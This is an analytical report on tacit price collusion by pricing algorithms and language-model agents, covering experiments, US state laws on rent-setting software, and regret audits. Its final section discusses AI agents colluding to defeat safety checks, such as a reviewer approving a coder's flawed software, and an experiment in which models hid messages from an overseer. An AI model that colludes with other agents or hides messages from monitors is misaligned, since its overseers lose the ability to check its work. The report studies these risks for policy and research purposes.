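A small price difference is enough to cause this. In the Gemini and DeepSeek market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. At those prices, each Gemini firm sells to 19.6% of buyers and earns 0.167, while each DeepSeek firm sells to 25.0% and earns 0.197. Gemini could have matched the lower price but seldom did, so the gap persisted. Economists call this pattern price leadership, in which one firm holds a high price and the others profit by charging slightly less.

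Fish and colleagues found something similar when they gave two copies of GPT-4 different instructions. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the undercutting instructions charged less than its rival and earned more. The rival, which had the profit instructions, charged less than it did against a copy with the same instructions. Two firms using the same model can therefore earn unequal profits because their instructions are worded differently.

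These results weaken the case that a firm would choose a high-pricing agent for its own benefit. It would do better to slightly undercut a competitor that uses one. But if every firm reasoned this way, none would use an agent that keeps prices high.

### Pairs that divide a market between them

Competitors can also collude by dividing the market between them. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, studied this with two firms that each choose how much to make of two goods. The price of each good falls as the firms make more of it. The experiment follows an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, in which each firm could make a unit of one good for 40 and a unit of the other for 50, and each good's price was 100 minus half the total quantity made of it.

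If the firms compete at those values, each makes about 47 units of the good that costs it less to produce and about 27 of the other. Both goods sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its lower-cost good, it earns the most, 1,800 a round, by making 60 units and charging 70.

The researchers compared three pairs in which both firms used the same model with three pairs in which the firms used models from different providers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They rated each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), based on how much the firms specialised and how concentrated each good's sales were. In 90 runs with no measures against collusion, the average rating was 3.1, and half the runs showed severe collusion.

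According to Lee, pairs of agents from different providers in the study had broadly similar ratings to pairs using the same model. This is consistent with Lee's own overall comparison, which was in a quite different kind of market.

The ratings, however, do not measure prices. In Lin's experiment, one firm often ended up making about 80 units of a good and the other about 5. That is close to a complete division of the market, but the 85 units would sell for 57.50, less than the competitive price of 63. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues provide good evidence that agents from different providers can divide a market, but we cannot tell from the ratings alone whether customers paid more.

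### Which differences weaken collusion?

Competitors' agents can differ in more than their provider. Keppo and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a two-seller market. Most of their agents ran on the same open-source DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. They ran each pairing ten times, stopping each run after 1,000 rounds or once the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

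| Pairing | Price | Above the competitive price of 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | About 0% |
| Patient agent and short-sighted agent | 1.62 | 10% |
| Agent that sees its rival's past prices and agent that does not | 1.58 | 7% |
| Model with 32 billion parameters and model with 14 billion | 1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
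| Language model and Q-learning program that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% |

#### Patience

The prompt told patient agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted agents to use 0, so that only the current round mattered to the short-sighted ones. The threat of punishment cannot deter a short-sighted agent, and pairing one with a patient agent reduced the price increase from 22% to 10%.

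Even that 10% may not come from collusion. If a patient seller's rival always replies with the price that earns it the most in the short run, the patient seller does best by charging about 1.64, and the rival replies with about 1.55. Their average price is then about 8% above the competitive level, without any threats. In a typical run the patient agent charged 1.65 and the short-sighted one 1.60. The slow online shop raises its price for the same reason, because it knows the fast one will follow.

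#### Access to data

When only one agent could see its rival's past prices, the increase fell to 7%. In a typical run, the agent without this information kept its price near 1.60. The other raised its price, got no response, and then undercut its rival at 1.55. The patience condition with imperfect detection predicts this smaller increase, because an agent that cannot see a price cut cannot punish it.

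Keppo and colleagues see this as support for the Justice Department's case against RealPage. The support is indirect, because the experiment hid a rival's posted prices, which customers can normally see, while the case concerns private records. The experiment does support the more general point that firms find it harder to keep prices high when one cannot monitor the other.

#### Size

Pairing a large model with a smaller one hardly lowered the price, though the agents took 458 rounds to settle on average instead of 195. In a typical run, the large model kept its price fairly steady while the small one experimented and gradually followed it. The large model then charged 1.75 and the small one about 1.80. The large model, which had led on price, took the larger share of sales, the opposite of what happened to Gemini in Lee's markets.

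Each model could see the other's prices, and both had instructions to value future profit. Using models of different sizes didn't change either condition, which probably explains why it did so little to prevent high prices.

#### A different kind of algorithm

When a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, prices never settled within 1,000 rounds. The language model tried to keep its price steady, but the Q-learning program jumped between prices, and the language model eventually lowered its own. The increases of 2% and 8% somewhat understate what customers paid, because the researchers report only the lower of the two final prices for runs that did not settle.

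A longer experiment might also have produced a different result, because trained Q-learning programs can take tens of thousands of rounds to coordinate with a new partner.

#### A check with GPT-5-mini

Keppo and colleagues repeated some tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs for each. Prices were 57% above the competitive level with two patient agents, 36% above it with unequal patience, and 42% above it with unequal data. These differences between agents lowered prices by at least as many percentage points as they had with the DeepSeek model. But even the mismatched GPT-5-mini agents charged more than matched DeepSeek agents did relative to the competitive price, which the DeepSeek agents exceeded by 22%.

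Here, lower prices came with higher profits. The matched agents charged about 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.92. If both firms charge 2.31, Δ is only about 0.14. If both charge 2.00, the average price with unequal patience, Δ is about 0.96. The mismatch helped customers and brought the firms close to the full monopoly profit. Whether differences between agents "weaken collusion" can therefore depend on whether researchers measure prices or profits.

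### Different settings for the same model

A firm that rents a model also decides what information to give it and how often to query it. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) varied these settings in *How language model agents reshape price competition* and found that the same model could produce near-monopoly or near-competitive prices.

The first set-up was close to that of Fish and colleagues, in which the model names a price every round after reading a detailed record that includes its rival's prices. Two such agents charged about the monopoly price. Having the model give probabilities for several prices, instead of naming one, made no real difference. Hiding the rival's prices or replacing the record with a summary roughly halved the excess over the competitive price.

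When the researchers combined all these changes and consulted the model only once every 50 rounds, the excess fell to 13% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. They ran each version five times and the results varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

The agents' written plans suggest that information mattered so much because agents with less of it paid little attention to their rival, which made deliberate coordination unlikely. When agents had a detailed record and could see rival prices, at least 96% of their plans discussed the rival. When they had only summaries and rival prices were hidden, at most 6% did, and the agents wrote mainly about which of their own prices had been profitable.

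The difference was even larger in a market for identical products, where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Customers received 15% of the total gains from trade when the two agents had the detailed record, and 95% when the agents received summaries and could not see each other's prices.

#### When only one firm hides the rival's prices

The effect is less predictable when the firms choose different settings. In one run with identical products, an agent with the detailed record competed with one that received summaries but could still see its rival's prices. Both ended up near the maximum price of 0.36, while competitive prices would have been below about 0.13. The agent with the summaries occasionally charged slightly less and took 66% of the profit.

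In another run, the agent with the summaries could not see its rival's prices. The average price fell to 0.26, still far above the competitive level, and that agent took 71% of the profit. It had learned from its own sales that high prices worked, because its rival kept returning to them. Hiding prices from one firm does not guarantee competition if the other firm keeps its price high.

Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". It resembles the way DeepSeek profited from Gemini's high price, but the profit was not always divided the same way. Two agents using another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, with slightly different settings shared the profit equally when they did not reason before answering. With moderate reasoning, one of them took 96%. These are single runs, so they don't show how often such outcomes occur.

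### Where the studies disagree

Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage competitors to use different kinds of algorithm, because their language model failed to coordinate with Q-learning programs. But in one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, a language model competed against a simple rule that raised its price one step after a round with a sale and lowered it one step after a round without one. From the third round on, the language model matched the rule's price. The two then shared the customers, which the rule counted as a sale, so it raised its price and the language model followed. Both reached the maximum price by round 21. Different algorithms can coordinate easily if one responds in a way the other can predict.

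The studies also reach different conclusions about how the number of sellers affects collusion. Keppo and colleagues report price increases of 36% with three copies of the DeepSeek model, 11% with four and 3% with five, and conclude that collusion breaks down as more sellers join. However, they compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls to about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Measured against those prices, the increases are 46%, 23% and 15%.

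Adding sellers still made coordination harder in their experiment, and five sellers never settled. But four copies of Claude or Gemini coordinated with little trouble in Lee's experiment. In single runs by Bichler and colleagues, three agents with detailed records kept undercutting each other, while four stayed at the maximum price. The number of competitors that prevents collusion probably depends on the model.

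Neither Lee nor Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that agents from one provider reliably collude more than agents from several. But Lee gave every agent the same prompt and the same kind of record, regardless of provider. Real competitors who choose different providers would probably also write their own instructions and supply their own data, and those differences could lower prices more than using different models does. Competitors who buy a finished pricing agent from one vendor may share the model, instructions and data settings.

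## Which rules reach which kind of coordination?

Most US rules on pricing software depend on a link between competitors, such as an agreement, a common vendor or a pool of private data. Separately built algorithms usually have no such link, so these rules mostly don't cover them. Two proposals focus on pricing behaviour instead. One would ban algorithms that react to rivals in certain ways, and the other would use audits to check whether a seller could have earned more by charging other prices.

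In the table, a vendor "without pooled data" uses each client's own records and rivals' public prices. The New York and New Jersey laws apply only to housing.

| Rule and status | Shared vendor with pooled data | Shared vendor without pooled data | Separately built algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1: in force | Yes, if the rivals agreed; pooling helps to show that they did | Only with other evidence that the rivals agreed | No, unless the firms themselves agreed |
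| California, conspiracy ban: in force | Yes, if the software is part of a conspiracy | Yes, on the same condition, because public prices count as competitor data | Probably not, because the firms have no algorithm in common |
| California, coercion ban: in force | Yes, if someone coerces a firm to adopt the recommended price | Yes, on the same condition | No, because nobody imposes a common recommendation |
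| New York, ban on landlords' use: attorney general cannot enforce it for now | Yes, because following the software counts as an agreement | Yes, because public rents count | Yes on a literal reading, if the program collects rents from two other landlords |
| New York, ban on facilitating agreements: in force | Yes, if the vendor helps landlords agree not to compete | Yes, on the same condition | No, because no one stands between the landlords |
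| New Jersey: from 1 July 2027 | Yes, because the vendor processes owners' private data | Possibly, if the vendor holds private records or helps owners reach a tacit agreement | Only if the owners' conduct shows mutual consent |
| Ban on certain algorithms: 2018 proposal | Yes, if the program has a banned property | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Regret audit: proposal | Yes, because it tests each seller's prices | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, for the same reason |

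### California counts public data but still requires more than software

California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*. The law defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to recommend, set or influence a price or another commercial term. The data can be public or private, as Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* notes, and "price" includes what employers pay their workers.

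A firm breaks the law if it uses or distributes such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or if it coerces another firm to adopt the algorithm's recommendation. Using one is not illegal by itself. The conspiracy ban mostly confirms that an unlawful agreement stays unlawful when software carries it out. The coercion ban is a bigger change, but Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025) notes that the law does not define "coerce".

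In Harrington and Ortner's model, the vendor threatens to cut off any hotel that overrides its prices. That threat may or may not count as coercion under California law. If a California court ruled that it did, the vendor could be liable without proof that the hotels agreed with one another.

AB 325 also makes lawsuits easier to start. A complaint must make a conspiracy plausible, but it does not have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Plaintiffs still have to prove the conspiracy later. The lower standard for complaints applies to California antitrust conspiracy claims generally, including those that involve no software.

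### New York's wide definition and the First Amendment

New York's law took effect on 15 December 2025. Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) calls it the first state law to bar the use of algorithms to set rents. According to the New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (2025), it covers software that does all of the following:

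- It collects past or current prices, supply levels or lease dates from at least two landlords who do not belong to the same group.
- It processes that information by computer, which includes training an algorithm on it.
- It recommends rents, occupancy levels or other lease terms to a landlord.

The definition does not require private data. One provision forbids anyone to facilitate an agreement among landlords not to compete, including by operating or licensing such software. Another covers landlords who set rents based on the software's recommendations, knowingly or with reckless disregard. It treats each landlord's use as an unlawful agreement, so nobody has to prove that the landlords agreed with each other.

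That second provision may cover more than its drafters intended. A landlord might write a program that reads the advertised rents of two nearby buildings and suggests $2,000 for a vacant apartment. The program collects and processes rents and recommends a price, and the law has no exemption for software that a landlord builds itself. On this reading, the provision covers a separately built algorithm even if no other landlord uses a pricing algorithm.

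RealPage challenged the provision as a restriction on free speech. On 29 September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni of the federal court in Manhattan issued a preliminary injunction that stops the state's attorney general from enforcing it. She held that a price recommendation is commercial speech even when software produces it, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026). A state may restrict commercial speech only if the restriction reasonably fits the state's goal. Caproni thought the provision probably failed this test, because it would stop a landlord from following the advice of a consultant who had merely used software to analyse public rents.

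Caproni called the decision a "close call", and Eslinger (2026) reports in *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* that she found RealPage only "marginally" likely to win. The injunction does not cover the ban on facilitating agreements or bind private plaintiffs, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026). The attorney general asked her on 14 October to reconsider. RealPage opposed the request later that month, according to Monterose (2026) in *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

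### New Jersey and Connecticut put more weight on private data

DLA Piper (2026) counts New Jersey as the fourth state to regulate rent-setting algorithms expressly. Its governor signed the FAIR Act on 20 July 2026, but the act does not take effect until 1 July 2027. New York's definition requires software to perform every step on its list, whereas any one of three activities is enough under the New Jersey Legislature's *Forbidding the Algorithmic Inflation of Rent (FAIR) Act* (2026):

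- collecting nonpublic information from two or more owners to process with an algorithm that sets or recommends rents
- setting rents with an algorithm that processes another owner's nonpublic information or that trained on it
- setting or recommending rents for two or more owners with "the same or a substantially similar" algorithm, if it facilitates parallel pricing coordination.

Information is nonpublic if the public cannot get it for free. A paid survey of local rents would therefore be nonpublic unless the same figures were free elsewhere. If the survey were mixed with public listings, the whole mixture would count as nonpublic. The act exempts free public rent estimates, research that plays no part in setting rents, and spreadsheets that use no AI and need a person to do the analysis.

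Under the act's wording, a vendor can collect private information without using one owner's records to price another's apartments. A vendor that receives leases from ten landlords and keeps them in separate accounts has still collected private information from two or more owners. A court might decide that the legislature meant only pooled data, but the ban on using "any other" owner's information already covers pooling, which gives some support to the view that collecting data without pooling it also counts.

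The act defines parallel pricing coordination as a tacit or express agreement on rents. It describes a tacit agreement as mutual consent without spoken or written communication, which a pattern of conduct may demonstrate. This definition could bring the act close to covering tacit collusion. If two landlords' separate programs follow each other's rents upward, they create a pattern, but the landlords may not know what their programs have learned, so it is hard to see what they would have consented to.

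Lowenstein Sandler suggests that New Jersey's focus on nonpublic information and parallel pricing may make its act harder to challenge than New York's. New Jersey's act also prevents towns from passing conflicting ordinances. Jersey City's ordinance covers data from public databases, so the narrower state law may replace it.

Connecticut's rent law, from late 2025, appears even narrower because it covers software that uses competitors' nonpublic data. It would apply to a shared vendor that pools such data, but not to the other two arrangements in the table.

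A law that covers only private data is easier to defend in court. But it can miss part of the harm if landlords can price jointly without pooling much private data, as Calder-Wang and Kim's results for LRO suggest they can.

### What if two rivals rent the same language model?

Suppose two landlords use the same general-purpose language model. Each gives it private occupancy records and a list of rivals' advertised rents, then asks what to charge. The developer keeps the two accounts separate, and neither landlord knows about the other.

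In California, the model seems to fit the definition of a common pricing algorithm, because two persons use it and it draws on competitor data. But Bloomberg Law's *California Expands Its Antitrust Law for Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) reports that legislative staff thought firms with their own pricing software would be unaffected. A landlord who writes its own instructions for a rented model could plausibly claim that exemption. Whether the model fits the definition matters little here, because the landlords have not conspired and nobody has coerced them.

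New York's blocked provision would probably cover both landlords, since the model processes rents from several owners and recommends a rent. It would cover them equally if they used models from different developers, because coverage depends on where the data come from, whether or not the rivals share anything.

New Jersey's act comes closest to addressing the shared model. Two copies of one model are an obvious candidate for "the same or a substantially similar" algorithm, but a violation also requires at least a tacit agreement between the landlords, which two strangers do not have. The developer may face more risk from the rule on collecting information, because it receives private records from both landlords. The courts would have to decide whether a general-purpose chatbot counts as a coordinator under the act.

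Two hotels or online shops in the same position would fall outside both rent laws. Bichler and colleagues' experiments with different settings suggest that a court comparing two firms' software would learn more from the instructions and data than from the name of the model.

### Banning certain algorithms

Under the Sherman Act, two programs that learn to punish each other's price cuts are in much the same position as Cross's petrol stations, because prices are high but there is no agreement. In 2018, Harrington proposed dropping the agreement requirement for such programs and banning the use of pricing algorithms that support prices above the competitive level in specified ways.

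He reasons that courts look for communication because they can't observe a human manager's pricing strategy directly. An authority can examine a program's strategy by reading its code, or by giving the program invented market histories and recording the prices it chooses. This would work whether one vendor wrote the program or each firm built its own.

Deciding what to ban is hard because a ban on answering price cuts with price cuts would outlaw ordinary competition. In the two-firm simulation by Calvano and colleagues, programs that had settled at 1.78 charged about 1.54 after a rival's forced cut. If the rival had cut to 1.62, a firm trying only to earn the most in a single round would also have charged 1.54.

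Other parts of the pattern are stronger evidence of tacit collusion. When the rival charges 1.78, a firm earns the most that round by charging about 1.60, yet these programs stayed at 1.78. When the rival cut its price slightly, to 1.74, they dropped to about 1.54, although 1.59 would have earned more. Tacit collusion requires a program to pass up profit while prices are high and to overreact to a small cut.

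Harrington suggested finding such properties by experiment. Researchers would train many programs in simulated markets, look for features found in programs that set high prices but not in competitive ones, and train new programs without those features to see whether prices fall. The ban would miss programs that charge high prices without any threat, such as those that have stopped experimenting. The ban is also harder to apply to language models. Their pricing strategy is not written in readable code, and Fish and colleagues changed prices considerably by rewording the instructions, so a model that passed a test could behave differently with its owner's prompt.

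### An audit of what a seller could have earned

Jason Hartline, a computer scientist, and his co-authors proposed a test in 2024 and 2025 that does not involve reading any code. It uses only data from the algorithm's actual use, as Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, describe it. An auditor measures the seller's regret, meaning how much more it could have earned with other prices, given what its rivals charged. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines the simplest version as

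regret = (total profit from the best single price − actual total profit) ÷ number of rounds.

Suppose both firms in the two-firm market charge the monopoly price of 1.92 for 100 rounds, and each earns 0.338 a round. Against a rival at 1.92, the best single price would have been 1.66, which earns 0.410, so each firm's regret is 0.072 a round. If both had charged the competitive price of 1.47, no other price would have earned noticeably more, so regret would be about zero.

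Colluding sellers fail the audit because each keeps turning down the extra profit from undercutting. A seller that has learned badly also fails, since it too is missing profit. The audit therefore doesn't require deciding whether high prices come from threats or from incomplete learning.

Comparing a firm's profit with what the best single price would have earned can understate how much the firm could have gained by changing its prices. Suppose both firms charge 1.92 for 50 rounds and 1.47 for the other 50. The best single price, about 1.59, would have earned each firm only 0.027 more per round. Swap regret is a stricter measure that allows a different replacement for each price the firm charged. The firm could have earned 0.072 more per round when it charged 1.92 and almost nothing more when it charged 1.47, so its swap regret averages 0.036 per round.

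The stricter measure, swap regret, also protects against manipulation. A rival can exploit an algorithm that keeps only the simpler kind of regret low. Hartline and colleagues cite work in which a rival's simple fixed strategy led to prices above the competitive level. Many known algorithms guarantee low swap regret over time, so a firm could comply by choosing one of them.

#### What the audit can miss

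The auditor has to know what other prices would have earned, and a seller's own records can be misleading. In Wu and Zeevi's example, two sellers always move their prices together, and each concludes from its sales that 2.08 is its best price. An auditor who made the same estimate would find no regret, even though a seller facing a rival at 2.08 could earn about 7% more by charging 1.67. To detect that gain, the auditor needs rounds in which only one seller changed its price.

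The audit also depends on accurate cost data. In the earlier example, charging 1.92 would be the best response to a rival charging 1.92 if each unit cost 1.53 to make instead of 1. A seller that can inflate its reported costs can therefore pass the audit while charging the monopoly price. An auditor can check whether the same cost also explains the seller's prices when its rivals charge something else, but this works only if the rivals' prices vary enough.

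The audit can also single out the wrong firm. Of the two online shops that change prices at different speeds, the slow one could earn about $45 a day more by lowering its price from $107 if the fast one stayed at $102. The slow shop therefore has some regret, though it threatens nobody. The fast shop has zero regret, even though its quick responses make the higher prices possible. An auditor could tolerate regret of less than half a percent of profit, but a generous tolerance would miss some mild collusion.

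### Can algorithms learn without exchanging information?

Hartline, Wang and Zhang also argue more generally against laws that try to suppress all communication between algorithms. They say past prices carry valuable information if a seller can earn more by responding to the pattern in them than by charging any single price. If the best single price earns $100 a day and responding to the pattern earns $105, the information is worth $5 a day.

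Hartline and colleagues' proof pairs a learning algorithm that eventually has no swap regret with one from a broad class that gradually abandons slightly worse choices. They construct games in which patterns of this kind persist however long the algorithms play, although each algorithm learns only from its own payoffs. They conclude that competent learning inevitably creates valuable information, and that requiring algorithms to be independent may work against competitive prices. They name the California and New York laws among their targets.

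The proof is narrower than "inevitably" suggests. It shows that learners of this kind create such information in some games, but not necessarily in every market. The paper also cites results in which some learning algorithms reach the competitive outcome in price competition. Prices can also be low even when valuable information is present.

The argument is strong against a rule that would forbid programs to influence each other at all. It is weaker against California's law, which requires a conspiracy or coercion. It is also weaker against limits on pooling signed leases, since a program can learn from its own profits without seeing a rival's private records. The argument is stronger against New York's blocked provision, because its wording may cover a program that only reads posted rents.

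### Telling agents not to collude

A much simpler option for owners of language-model agents is to tell them not to collude. Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini agents this instruction without explaining how to follow it. The average price charged by two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04, far below the competitive price of 1.47 and barely above the cost of 1. When the agents had unequal access to data, the average price fell from 2.09 to 1.44, close to the competitive level.

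These results come from five runs per pairing. At a price of 1.04, each firm earns about a tenth of what it would under ordinary competition. Two short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents also charged about 1.04 without the instruction, so this model may tend to price near cost whenever it is not keeping prices high. A firm would have little reason to keep an instruction that cut its profit so much, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that an authority could check whether the firm had kept it.

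Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a written ban on collusion in the agents' prompts made no reliable difference across 90 runs with the ban and 90 without it. But their ratings measured how far the firms specialised, and a firm that makes one good more cheaply has a legitimate reason to specialise, so an agent could obey the ban and still get a high collusion rating. In Keppo's market, an agent can lower its price to show that it is not colluding. The two studies also used different instructions and mostly different models, so they do not directly contradict each other.

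Enforcement worked better than the written ban. In another 90 runs, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published a set of rules with penalties, and a separate program applied the penalties when it found evidence of coordination. The average collusion rating fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on the scale of 0 to 4, and the share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% to about 6%. Unlike the ban in the prompt, the penalties changed which actions were profitable.

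Outside an experiment, someone has to find evidence of coordination. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found, across nine language models, that reading the agents' explanations does not reliably provide it. A marketplace that records every seller's prices and sales can find it more easily than an authority that sees only posted prices, but a marketplace that earns a commission on each sale may not always want prices to fall.

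## Is the pricing contrast a good guide to coordination among AI agents in general?

Besides setting prices, language-model agents screen job applicants, negotiate with suppliers, and write and check software. When thousands of agents run on one developer's model, the developer looks rather like RealPage, while agents from different developers look like separately built pricing algorithms. The comparison is a good guide to who can observe and correct the agents, but a poor guide to whether they will coordinate, because a model developer doesn't necessarily pool its customers' data or profit from high prices, and models from different developers often give the same answers.

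| Feature | Shared pricing vendor | Same-provider agents | Separately built pricing algorithms | Cross-provider agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled private data | Sometimes, as alleged of RealPage | Only if someone arranges it | No | Only if someone arranges it |
| Common objective | The vendor can build one in | Customers set the goals, but all copies have the same training | Each firm sets its own | Customers set the goals, and the models' training partly overlaps |
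| Identical decision rule | Usually | Much the same until customers add instructions and data | Only by copying or coincidence | No, but answers often agree |
| Contact between agents | Through the vendor | Possible, since many agents exchange text | Only through market prices | Possible, for the same reason |
| Who can see all sides | The vendor | The developer, if it compares customers' accounts | No single firm | No single developer |
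| Who can change them all | The vendor | The developer, for copies it hosts | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who is answerable | The vendor and its clients | Unsettled between developer and customers | Each firm, if the firms agreed | Unsettled, with more parties |

### Private data and the profit motive

RealPage's software could use one landlord's signed leases to recommend another landlord's rents. If two landlords' agents only share a language model, neither agent receives the other landlord's records unless someone chooses to connect them. A developer could make that connection by training a later model on both landlords' records, much as the federal settlement lets RealPage train on old leases.

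The developer would also gain little from raising its customers' prices. If it charges by the amount of text its model processes, it earns the same whether the recommended rent is $2,000 or $2,300. In Harrington's economic model of a hotel software vendor, even a specialist had no reason to raise the average price. A general-purpose developer has a weaker interest in any one industry's prices, since each industry is a small part of its business. The incentive would change if the developer took a share of its customers' profits.

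The objective is less clear-cut, because customers write the instructions but every copy of a model has the same training. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025), two software engineers, had two agents on Google's Gemini decide how much of two products to make. Each agent took over one product within two rounds when the prompt was about efficiency, but they had only partly specialised by round five when it was about dominating the market. Neither prompt told the agents to coordinate. Jain and Kiran suggest that the model may have learned from business writing to treat specialisation as the efficient outcome.

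If so, both firms received the same objective, which nobody had chosen for that market. But the evidence is thin, because each version ran for only ten rounds and the two engineers describe what the firms produced but not what customers paid. Both firms also used the same model, so the test cannot show whether two different models would have divided the market more slowly.

### Copies that expect each other to agree

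A vendor can align its clients' prices by designing the rule they all follow. Copies of a model might align without anyone designing them to, if each takes into account that its rival is a copy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, explains this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. A player facing a near-copy may cooperate because it reasons that the copy will probably make the same choice.

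The earlier example in which two firms can charge only 1.47 or 1.92 is a game of this kind. Let s be the probability, in one agent's estimate, that its rival will choose the same price as it does. With the profits from that example, the agent expects

0.34s + 0.12(1 − s) from the high price, and 0.22s + 0.37(1 − s) from the low one.

The high price is better if s is above 0.25/0.37, or about 0.68. An agent that is 70% sure its rival will match it would charge the monopoly price even in a single round. It would need no threat of punishment and no interest in future profit, so the patience condition for tacit collusion does not apply.

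Many decision theorists reject this reasoning. They argue that the rival makes its own choice and that the low price earns more either way. There is also no good evidence that pricing agents reason this way. Fish and colleagues did not tell their GPT-4 agents that the competitor was a program, let alone a copy, so the agents had little reason to consider that possibility. An experimenter could test whether agents reason this way by telling some that their rival runs on the same model and others that it does not.

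Hammond and colleagues discuss this reasoning as a possible way to reduce conflict between AI agents. Two copies negotiating for opposing sides might avoid threats because each expects the other to respond with threats of its own. The same disposition could therefore be useful in a dispute but harmful in a market, where customers benefit when firms don't cooperate.

### Agents with no reason to cheat on each other

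When firms collude on price, each is tempted to undercut the others. Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion more broadly, as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, including agents whose interests already coincide.

Suppose one agent writes software and another has to approve it, and the company rates both on how quickly they finish. Approving a flawed program benefits both agents. The gain from cheating, D − M in the patience condition, is zero or negative for each of them, so the arrangement can last without punishment.

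Coordination among AI agents matters because several safety methods rely on one system to check another, and the check fails if the two cooperate. Language-model agents have more ways to cooperate than pricing algorithms do, since they often exchange messages as part of their work.

Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Motwani and co-authors in which one model hid a message for another in ordinary-looking text while an equally capable overseer watched. GPT-4, since surpassed by newer models, got its message through undetected 26% of the time, and the older GPT-3.5 18%. Success rose when the sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Two agents from one developer might share such knowledge through their common training. An overseer from the same developer could have it too, while one from a different developer might miss the message.

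### How separate are models from different developers?

Agents from different developers often make the same mistakes, so buyers who hire from several developers may not get the independent judgement they want. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on about 12,000. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on many right answers.

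In the set of 71, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have produced 33%. In the set of 349, where most questions had ten possible answers, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, since a well-written wrong answer can mislead people and models alike. Even so, a second model is a much weaker check than an independent one would be.

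Models from the same developer agreed more often on their shared errors, but how much more depended on which models were compared. The estimates for the 71 models imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of their shared errors. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rises to about 74%, even when their developers differ. In the larger set, a common company added about seven points and a common architecture about eight, compared with five for higher accuracy.

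A regulator who counts developers can also mistake similar models for independent ones. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architecture as causes. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the study measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters toss separate coins to choose between 30% and 70% on every question, and half the events happen. Their errors have a correlation of 0.86 even though their forecasts are unrelated.

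Models that share much of their knowledge and make the same factual mistakes can still treat a competitor differently in a market. In Lee's experiment, Gemini and Claude agents always opened at different prices. Correlated errors are a reason to doubt that agents from different providers are independent, but they are not enough to show that such agents will collude.

### Most behaviour has no competitive price

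Researchers can measure collusion in a simulated market because they can calculate its competitive and monopoly prices. Few other tasks offer such benchmarks.

Hiring is an example. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate real CVs against real job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20% got none. If every firm used the same ranking, 75% would get none.

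Variety among models clearly helped, but the experiment can't show how much exclusion is too much. A fifth of the applicants may have been so unsuitable for the job that 20 careful human recruiters would also have rejected them. Kim and colleagues also cite Peng and Garg's argument that a common ranking can benefit applicants on average, since those who get offers have more employers to choose from. The firms also may not gain from rejecting the same people, so extra profit, the usual sign of collusion, could be missing.

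Some tasks allow a partial substitute for the Nash price. A company could plant known flaws in software and count how many a reviewing agent fails to report, first when the reviewer is a copy of the agent that wrote the software and then when it is a different model. The comparison would measure the harm from agreement between agents. It would not distinguish deliberate cooperation from a shared blind spot, but the company would want to fix either one.

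### Who can watch and correct the agents

The pricing contrast is most useful for showing how a shared supplier can change many agents at once. The RealPage settlement can reach thousands of buildings because one company supplies the software. Similarly, a model developer can change every customer's agents by retraining a model it hosts, changing the model's standing instructions or withdrawing it.

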